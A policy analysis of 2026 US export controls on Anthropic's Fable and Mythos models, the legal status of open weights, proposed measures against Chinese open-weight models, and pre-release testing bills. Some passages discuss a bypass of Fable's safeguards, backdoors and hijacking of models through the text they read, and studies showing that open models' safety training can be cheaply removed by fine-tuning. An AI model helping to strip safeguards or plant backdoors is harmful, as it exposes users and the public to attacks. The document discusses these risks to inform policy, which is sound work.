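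Anthropic's later tests support them on the central fact, since every model the company tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who read Amazon's paper, was equally unimpressed. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work and then needed several manual steps to use the answers. She thought nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. She was at least partly right. Anthropic blocked the technique, but its new classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding.

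None of this shows what a skilled attacker could have extracted from Fable with more effort. Stamos tells Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Mythos stands out because it can search a huge body of code for hours and then write complete chains of exploits, and that Amazon did not claim to have made Fable do this. thezvi proposes a direct test using unpatched software in which Mythos had exploited a flaw that weaker models could not. Testers would see whether people using the bypass on Fable did better than people using those weaker models. This would have measured the marginal risk that the US government assumed when it issued the order.

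Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reports he said that CAISI makes such assessments. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the evaluation Kessler relied on must have been about the danger of the underlying model, and the government has not explained why that evaluation justified a worldwide ban.

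### A letter to one company and the meaning of "export"

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The bureau normally publishes a rule to change them for everyone, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which privately and immediately requires a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Commerce has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

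The provisions Lutnick cited are narrower than the order. Section 744.22 of the regulations concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, so it is hard to see how it supports a ban on customers in Britain or Japan. Lutnick also relied on a section of the 2018 Act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had followed the section's notice and interagency process. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether open-weight models had the same capability. Kessler later told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the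 law did not require one.

A more basic dispute is whether Anthropic's customers received an export at all. Under section 734.13, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An Anthropic engineer who can open the weights file probably receives technology in this sense, but a customer who types a question receives only an answer and never sees the file. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a considerable stretch to call that exchange a release, because BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

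The government could respond that access eventually gives away the technology, because a customer who collects enough answers can train an imitation of the model on them (distillation). But the regulations already deal with a similar case. They exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, from deemed exports, even though someone who has it can laboriously reconstruct the source code.

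Another theory treats the models' answers as the export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include equipment and software for cyberattacks. This theory is plausible for a working exploit but much less so for help with a spreadsheet, and Lutnick restricted both models as a whole, not just certain kinds of answer. Rozenshtein also points out that in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House would have had little reason to do this if existing law clearly covered such use.

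The courts did not rule on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued to overturn it on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026), but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The power remains useful to the government even though its legal basis is uncertain. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route for sharing new models with the government before release. A developer with a product to sell may prefer to comply rather than spend months contesting the bureau's authority.

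### Why published weights fall outside the rules

The legal position on weights is almost the reverse. Rozenshtein regards them as the clearest fit for export control because the weights file is itself the technology, but this holds only while the developer keeps the file private.

15 CFR § 734.7(a) excludes unclassified technology and software from export controls once it has been made "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). SLAC's *Publicly Available* lists "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public" as one way to do this. GLM-5.2 easily fits this description because it has a permissive MIT licence. A model might not qualify if its licence limits who may pass the file on.

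The government once put some model weights on the export control list. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS created an entry for them, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, more computation than almost any developer had then used. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* states that weights freely available to the public were exempt.

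Open models also affected the controls on closed ones. The entry did not apply to any model trained with less computation than the most advanced published model, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, so the threshold would have risen with each larger open release. The exemption roughly accounted for marginal risk, on the assumption that restricting a model's weights achieves little when a model at least as large is free to download. It also meant that a foreign company could have loosened the controls on American closed models by publishing a large enough model of its own.

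The control had almost no practical effect. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes 4E091 as currently unenforced. Either way, Lutnick had no working category for model weights in June 2026, which may be one reason he resorted to a letter.

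The exclusion for published material is only a regulation, so Commerce could narrow it. The department has already made exceptions for certain encryption software and for files that a 3D printer can use directly to make a firearm, both of which stay under control after publication. The separate rules for military technology are stricter. Centre Law Group's *Publication is not a Panacea* explains that, under those rules, publishing technical data removes it from control only if the publisher had permission. Commerce could write a similar exception for weights above some level of cyber capability, and an American developer would then need a licence before releasing them. But the exception would not recall copies already in circulation, and a Chinese developer uploading its own model from Beijing would have little reason to apply for a licence.

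### Where export controls could still act

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but "only at the right chokepoints". One way to test this is to look for something a model's developer or user still needs that must pass through a company the US government can compel.

Unpublished weights meet that description when an American company holds them. A licence requirement could delay or prevent their release, but the strongest open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese. To affect those, Washington has to limit what their developers get from others. It can restrict their access to advanced chips, or cut them off from American suppliers through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. Either measure might slow the next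 model, but a criminal who already has GLM-5.2 on a server could keep using it.

The government could also try to restrict American inference providers, which serve open-weight models to customers abroad. Its position would be weaker than it was against Anthropic. It would again have to show that remote use is an export, and the weights would be published material, which the regulations don't cover. The House bill might not help, since it concerns remote access to *controlled* technology.

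Some critics doubt that export controls work even on scarce inputs such as chips. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) notes that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening chip controls. This is a fair warning against expecting too much of controls, although the gap might have closed faster without them. The paper also argues that restrictions on American models drive customers to Chinese open ones. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after Lutnick's letter and advertised it as free of borders. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Price and quality must explain most of that rise, because the order came near the end of it. Still, foreign hospitals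 or banks that lost Fable overnight have a new reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off.

An earlier article in Just Security predicted that export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective". The prediction is convincing for weights that are already published, but less so for the chips needed to train later models. Khawam's claim is therefore strongest if it is about the pace of future releases. Criminal groups would notice the effect only later, if newer models reached them more slowly.

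### Whether publishing weights is speech

A licence requirement for American developers would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require people to get official permission before publishing something. Vagle (2026) acknowledges in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

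The closest precedent is the dispute over encryption in the 1990s, when the government controlled strong encryption software as a munition. In 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back printed three lines of encryption code on a T-shirt, labelled the shirt a munition, and urged people to wear it across the border (Fortune, 2026). Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas, and that the export licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not rule out all regulation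 of it.

These cases give developers of open-weight models limited support. People write and read source code, but weights come from training, and nobody can read billions of them as a statement of anything. Weights are more like object code, which the *Bernstein* panel deliberately left out of its holding. But researchers do publish weights to communicate results and let others check them, much as Bernstein wanted to do with his program. A court might give weights some protection and still uphold a narrow restriction aimed at what they can do to computer systems.

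Officials would face the same question under sanctions law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions, bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion LegalTech had already argued in its complaint that this exemption protected Fable and Mythos.

Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any system that licenses weights, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship, set the classic requirements. A licensing body must decide within a short, fixed time. To forbid publication, it must go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. The *Bernstein* panel found that the encryption rules failed this standard because an application could remain undecided indefinitely and a rejected applicant could not seek judicial review.

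Lutnick's order would also have failed that test. It took effect immediately, had no end date and gave no criteria for lifting the restriction, and the 2018 Act exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. If open weights had similar protections, a short deadline might expire before evaluators had finished testing a model, and a mistaken release can't be undone. Judges would also have to assess technical and perhaps classified evidence quickly. But with a deadline and a hearing, the government could block a release if it showed why the release was dangerous, which it never had to do in the Fable case.

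## US plans against Chinese open-weight models

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Between those dates, Trump administration officials argued over how to keep Americans from using Chinese models. Lutnick could take Fable 5 off the market with a letter because Anthropic had the only copy, but he had no such power over Moonshot. Most proposals therefore targeted American companies that host, buy or use Chinese models.

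Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that several of the ideas dated from 2025. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List and had drafted supply-chain rules against their models. The White House had considered making American hosts liable for security breaches, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director had considered a public warning. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and Kimi K3 had given advocates of restriction another chance.

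The New York Times also reported two harsher options, sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. Lutnick debated these options with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. According to an earlier Times report, covered in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the White House was leaning towards banning particular models rather than all Chinese ones.

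### The reasons for acting

Officials and their allies had several worries about Chinese models, and a measure that suits one of them may do nothing about another.

One concern was misuse for hacking, although AISI and CAISI found in the same month that Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models. Banning American companies from using the models is a poor way to prevent such misuse because, as Amodei pointed out in a 27 July post summarised by PPC Land, attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

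Hidden flaws are a better reason to restrict lawful users, because the company that adopts a flawed model is the likely victim. A developer could train in a backdoor (behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger) or publish a model that outsiders can easily hijack through the text it reads. An article in Just Security argues that testers can measure such weaknesses and that no Chinese model would come close to passing a proper standard. Running the model on American machines keeps the data away from China but does not remove a backdoor. The case for testing also applies to American models, and it does not justify restricting a Chinese model that passes.

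Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distillation. He wrote that the company had built an internal platform to copy American models on a large scale, and other officials repeated the accusation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that the administration distinguished ordinary distillation, which it supports, from covert operations that use fraudulent accounts. Bessent threatened to sanction the companies behind such operations and add them to the Entity List.

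Moonshot denied the charge, and the dates make the specific claim about Fable doubtful. Fable was public for three days in June and came back on 1 July, only 15 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert concluded that Kimi K3 was probably not trained on Fable's outputs. Moonshot could still have distilled older American models. But Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance (Uren 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*), even though OpenAI would have benefited from the opposite conclusion.

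Proof of distillation would support complaints about intellectual property and America's lead, but it would not show how dangerous the published model is. Just Security's article suggests that a wronged company go to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. That route looks weak for model weights, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's power does not extend to files sent over the internet.

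The last worry is that American companies will become dependent on Chinese models, and some officials fear that Beijing wants this. The three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese. Seven senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise the models, citing the programme to remove Huawei equipment from American telephone networks. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2026) describes how Congress first provided $1.9 billion for that programme, then another $3 billion as approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, with the work still unfinished after six years. Sharma thinks the comparison fails for the weights, which users can keep for ever and replace with another model fairly cheaply, but works better for the chips, cloud services and trained engineers that gather around a family of models. On this view, whoever supplies the next release holds the power,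 and banning the current one does little to reduce it.

### What each measure would do

The Entity List restricts exports from the United States, and Commerce by default refuses licences to supply listed companies, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains. An American who downloads published weights sends nothing to Moonshot, which is why Just Security's article calls the plan a puzzling attempt to put export controls on imports. Axios nevertheless reported that a listing would effectively cut off American access. It might do so by making companies cautious, since a company that sent Moonshot private technical details about a fault could need a licence, and its lawyers might prefer another supplier.

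Commerce already put Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025. The company later published GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face, an American company, used it to investigate the July break-in. A listing can still make it harder for a developer to train its next model, but existing chip controls have much of that effect.

Sanctions would go further, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare a national emergency and forbid Americans to deal with a named company. Sanctioning Moonshot would stop Americans paying for its own service. It could also make it harder for large American hosts to offer Kimi K3, because the model's licence requires them to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. But downloading the weights involves no payment, and the Act's exemption for informational materials might protect them.

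The proposed cloud ban concerns business with the developers, so it would mainly stop them from renting machines. It would not clearly stop an American cloud company from running weights it had downloaded for free. The ban would probably also need emergency powers, because Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In November the department took the narrower step of restricting chip sales. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

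Hosting liability is the option most relevant to attackers, because a host can see requests. Under the order considered in 2025, American companies could have hosted Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Nobody can honestly guarantee the security of a large language model, so a strict version would amount to a ban on hosting. The effect of a milder version would depend on what a host had to do to limit its liability and on which breaches counted. The host is an obvious party to hold responsible if a backdoor leaks a customer's data. Holding it responsible is much harder to justify if a customer uses the model to break into another company, but only liability for that kind of breach would give hosts a reason to screen for attackers. An executive order could not impose such duties on private companies without a statute behind it.

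The supply-chain rules that Commerce drafted have a more natural legal basis, since the department can already block Americans from acquiring risky technology from foreign adversaries. Restrictions on government purchasing have the firmest basis, because the government is deciding what it will use itself. The annual defence law of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Other agencies have been less strict. Reuters found in September 2026 that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

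| Measure | Legal route | Whom it binds | What it could stop | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Export regulations | Suppliers of controlled US products and technology | Sales to the developer | Threatened; no listing over distillation |
| Sanctions | Emergency powers | Americans dealing with the developer | Payments and contracts | Threatened; not imposed |
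| Cloud ban | Probably emergency powers | US cloud companies | Renting machines to the developer | Not adopted; narrower chip rule issued in November |
| Hosting liability | Executive order backed by a statute | US hosts | Some or all US hosting | Not adopted |
| Supply-chain rules | Commerce's powers over foreign technology | US companies acquiring the models | Lawful business use | Drafted in 2025; not adopted |
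| Procurement bans | Defence law and purchasing rules | Agencies and their suppliers | Official use | In force for DeepSeek at the Pentagon |
| Security warning | None needed | Nobody | Use by cautious companies | Discussed; no NSA advisory known |

A criminal who already has Kimi K3 on a server could ignore every measure in the table. Hosting liability might stop someone who uses an American inference provider, but that person could download the weights or find a foreign host. The Entity List and the cloud ban might delay a stronger model, which would help defenders while the delay lasted.

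### What a ban on use would involve

Senator Josh Hawley proposed something close to a complete ban in January 2025. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have prohibited the import of AI technology developed in China, and critics said it would make ordinary use of DeepSeek illegal. Congress has not passed it. The July proposals resembled Hawley's, according to the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank that opposes a ban.

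*Where the Weight Lies* (Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and John Speed Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty (a country's control over the technology it relies on).

A ban would need to define a Chinese model, which is difficult because other companies build on Chinese models. The American company Anysphere built Composer 2, the model in its coding tool Cursor, on a version of Kimi. Thomson Reuters says it substantially retrained Alibaba's Qwen and runs the result on its own infrastructure. If the ban covered every descendant of a Chinese model, both companies would have to start again from a different model. If a model could count as American after enough retraining, officials would have to decide how much was enough, and a small amount might leave a hidden flaw in place.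 The Atlantic Council also raises the case of a derivative hosted in Europe.

The US government could most easily enforce restrictions at the large download sites and cloud companies, many of which are American. For example, it could order Hugging Face to take down Kimi K3. But copies would remain elsewhere, and an inspector could not easily tell which model a company was running on its own machines. Honest companies would still follow legal advice to comply.

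A ban on downloading would also raise the free speech question again, this time for readers as well as publishers. Sharma thinks such a ban may be unlawful, and says this is why every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing.

Other countries would not have to adopt US restrictions, and many value the control that open-weight models give them. Washington has some influence over their choices, however. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma argues that restrictions cannot replace offering a better alternative, and that American developers mostly treat open models as a side project.

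### The two letters

The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other companies and founders wrote to the administration on 22 July. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded were using open-weight models in their products. They argued that denying American start-ups models that foreign competitors could still use would work as "a tax on intelligence".

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other large companies backed a second letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which appeared on 24 July. The number of signatories roughly doubled within a day, as OpenAI and Google joined, and reached 77 by 28 July, according to ComplexDiscovery. In September, Sharma put the number at more than 230. That figure may belong to a separate Nvidia alliance on open security tools, for which The Decoder reports the same number of members.

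The second letter's signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need capabilities comparable to attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" (version posted by Microsoft, 2026). They asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared data and testing tools, and no premature restrictions. They wanted distillation addressed through targeted legal remedies for theft.

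Hugging Face's experience supports the claim about defenders, at least for incident response. The letter's argument that wide access leads to safer models is less convincing. Outside researchers can find a flaw in Kimi K3, but they cannot get a fix installed on every downloaded copy, as browser maintainers nearly can. Amodei disputed this part of the letter and thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers.

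Many signatories also had a commercial interest in cheap models. Michele Catasta of Replit, a coding company that signed, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set "an awful precedent" and that Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices. That interest does not make the objection wrong, since a restriction that raises costs for thousands of businesses needs a security benefit to justify it, and nobody had shown one for most of the July options.

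### What OpenAI and Anthropic wanted

A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies had brought it an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both privately pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and cheaper Chinese models threatened to force down their prices. David Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

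OpenAI's public position was more favourable to open models. It signed the industry letter and told the Times that open and closed models both had a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. Co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios he had not been involved in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. But Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive who warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology.

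Anthropic did not sign the letter and declined to comment to the Times. In his post of 27 July, Amodei wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked instead for controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models.

The reports and the denials are partly compatible. A company can lobby for measures that would hurt Chinese developers without asking for a ban on open weights, as Anthropic does in public. Brockman spoke only for himself and only about a ban. But the lobbying reports rely on unnamed sources, and Axios' source did not say which companies had asked for what, so it remains unproven that Anthropic or OpenAI privately asked for more than it defended in public. Their opponents also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips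 to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open ones. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, told the Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

### Discouragement without a ban

Ball had suggested in July that the government could achieve much of what it wanted without a ban. The Stack quotes him as saying that agencies need only issue "soft law that creates FUD", meaning non-binding guidance that spreads fear, uncertainty and doubt. Banks, insurers and other regulated companies would then avoid Chinese models to stay out of trouble. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes a longer passage, in which Ball added that officials should not frighten the largest cloud companies out of serving the models, because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers". The Decoder treats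 his comments as a prediction, while The Stack reads them as advice from someone whose employer would gain.

The prediction was fairly accurate. One of Axios' sources described the policy as "slower and more durable" than a ban and pointed to purchasing rules, threats of listing and public pressure on companies. The chairmen of two House committees have also investigated American companies' use of Chinese AI and written to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. Companies would find such pressure hard to challenge in court because there is no binding rule to overturn.

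It is a weak security policy, however, because it works on companies that have compliance departments and something to lose, and almost no one who breaks into networks fits that description. The most useful point for cybersecurity is Ball's warning about large cloud companies. These companies are better placed than an obscure host to monitor how customers use a model, so driving the models off their services could leave attackers less closely watched.

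### From threats to disclosure

Early in August the White House settled on a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for dealing with Kimi K3, and that limits on Chinese models were still being negotiated separately. The Times reported the same month that the administration had moved away from sanctions and bans after the outcry from Silicon Valley and was focusing on making American models more competitive.

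The letters were probably not the only reason. Even before Kimi K3 existed, the administration was delaying additions to the Entity List because of relations with Beijing. In June, Reuters reported that it had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies it had flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions (Malay Mail, 2026). Industry officials likewise expected no hard measures before President Xi's visit in September. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) notes that the visit passed without a listing and that none had followed by mid-October.

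Reuters reported in November that the Treasury and Kratsios' office had discussed a milder plan, which would require American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The requirement would apply to Airbnb, for example, which uses Qwen in its customer service agent. The aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration or would become a formal rule, and by early December it was still a proposal.

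Disclosure could help customers if it told them about their exposure. Airbnb says it runs a limited number of Chinese models, all through approved American providers that keep its data separate. A notice that named only Qwen would make Airbnb look the same as a company that sends its customers' messages to a server in China. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the idea of disclosure and argued that risks remain even when companies run the models themselves. He is right about hidden flaws, so a useful notice would also have to state whether anyone had tested the model for them.

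## Proposals to test every sufficiently capable model before release

Several proposals would require tests of any model above a certain level of capability, whether American or Chinese, open or closed. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), thinks such a rule is easier to justify in law than one aimed at openness, because regulators ordinarily ask how likely and how foreseeable a harm is. But most of the proposals assume the developer will still control the model after the test. A developer that publishes weights gives up that control, so its model should have to pass a harder test. The developers of the strongest open-weight models are also in China, where American law cannot force them to have their models tested.

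### Amodei's two fears and three measures

Dario Amodei set out his case for testing in a post Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, while the White House was considering bans on Chinese models. His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights. Amodei thinks the worst model might be one China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

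His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they act in ways their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may make these risks higher, because developers lose control of published models.

Two of his three measures mainly address the first fear. He would stop sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China and crack down on smuggling, because he argues that China cannot make enough chips of its own to overtake the United States. He would also act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He thinks distillation can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

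The third measure, mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks, addresses the second fear. It would apply to both open and closed models but exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. Amodei wants the tests to establish whether open models pose an extra risk and whether developers can reduce it. This is fairer than a ban, but he does not say in the post what result would count as a failure or who could then stop the release.

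### Who would examine a model, and who could stop it

The current American arrangement is voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a framework in which developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Semafor reported that the White House discussed the details with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish them. People familiar with the plan told Politico that it would cover only the top products of American developers and leave out cheaper software, so it would not cover Kimi K3, whose developer is not American. Semafor's columnist thought the real use of the arrangement was to give the government a head start on new capabilities, including offensive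 ones. That may be worth having, but it is a different task from deciding whether a model is safe to release.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked the administration in May for stricter measures. CNA reported that the group wanted CAISI to develop mandatory requirements, Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department, and the government to withhold contracts from companies whose models failed. Losing federal contracts would hurt Microsoft or OpenAI but would have little effect on Moonshot, which has none. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups also called for government-set safety standards and compulsory independent audits.

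OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes requiring a CAISI evaluation before the most capable models are released publicly. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would have the NSA test sufficiently capable models before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment.

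Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill that Anthropic drafted. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each large developer and its models, and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Commerce would have to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model beyond its developer's control could foreseeably and soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. On 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation that included government authority to block models judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

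*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes oversight modelled on that of nuclear plants and large banks. Federal agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, covering cyberattacks and other dangers, and set the safeguards required at each level. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models and check the safeguards during development. This would reveal problems earlier than testing the finished model. The framework does not mention open weights, and checking how well a company protects its weights against theft would not show what would happen if the company published them.

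| Proposal | Developers or models covered | Who examines | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House arrangement | Top American models, voluntarily | Federal government | Nothing |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (May) | Developers spending $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or earning $500 million a year from AI | CAISI | Enforcement by a new Commerce office; loss of contracts |
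| OpenAI blueprint | The most capable models | CAISI | Nothing |
| American AI Security Act | Covered foundation models | NSA | Failure to follow recommendations, unless the review is late |
| Anthropic draft bill | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Developers of the most advanced models | Federal examiners inside the company | Not specified |

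Thresholds based on revenue or spending are a poor measure of capability, especially for open models, because a company that gives its model away may earn little from it. Distillation and better training methods also reduce the cost of reaching a given level of capability, and GLM-5.3 is less than half the size of its predecessor. A small company could therefore publish a model with strong hacking skills and remain exempt. A short, inexpensive screening test for every large release, followed by a full examination of models near the frontier, would avoid this gap and still protect start-ups and universities.

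The provision for late reviews also needs changing for open models. If the government misses its deadline on a closed model, the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model when the results arrive, but it can't do this with weights it has already published. A law could let developers release closed models after the deadline but require a court decision, made within a short fixed time, before anyone publishes the weights of an unexamined model.

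Anthropic's draft comes closest to the free-speech protections that Vagle recommends, because the government would have to prove its case in court. But the standard of proof is suited to a single catastrophe. A model that helped hundreds of criminal groups carry out modest intrusions could cause more than $1 billion in total damage, yet a judge might not be able to stop it unless the law let the court add those losses together.

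### Testing a model that anyone can alter

OpenAI wants CAISI to judge the risk of "the deployed system", including its safeguards. This makes sense for a closed model, because customers get the model and its safeguards together. It would understate the risk of an open model, because people who have the weights can cheaply undo its safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises several studies of this. In one, researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model using less than $200 of computing. In another, about 100 training examples were enough. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a well-meaning user may do this by accident.

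Testers therefore have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and should also ask how much more dangerous further training could make the model. OpenAI tested this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. It postponed the release in July for extra safety work, then fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks. The cybersecurity training used capture-the-flag challenges in an environment where the model could write and run code. The biology training used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web.

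The altered versions of gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both fields. They were at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology. OpenAI concluded that publishing the gpt-oss weights would not add substantially to the danger, and released them in August 2025.

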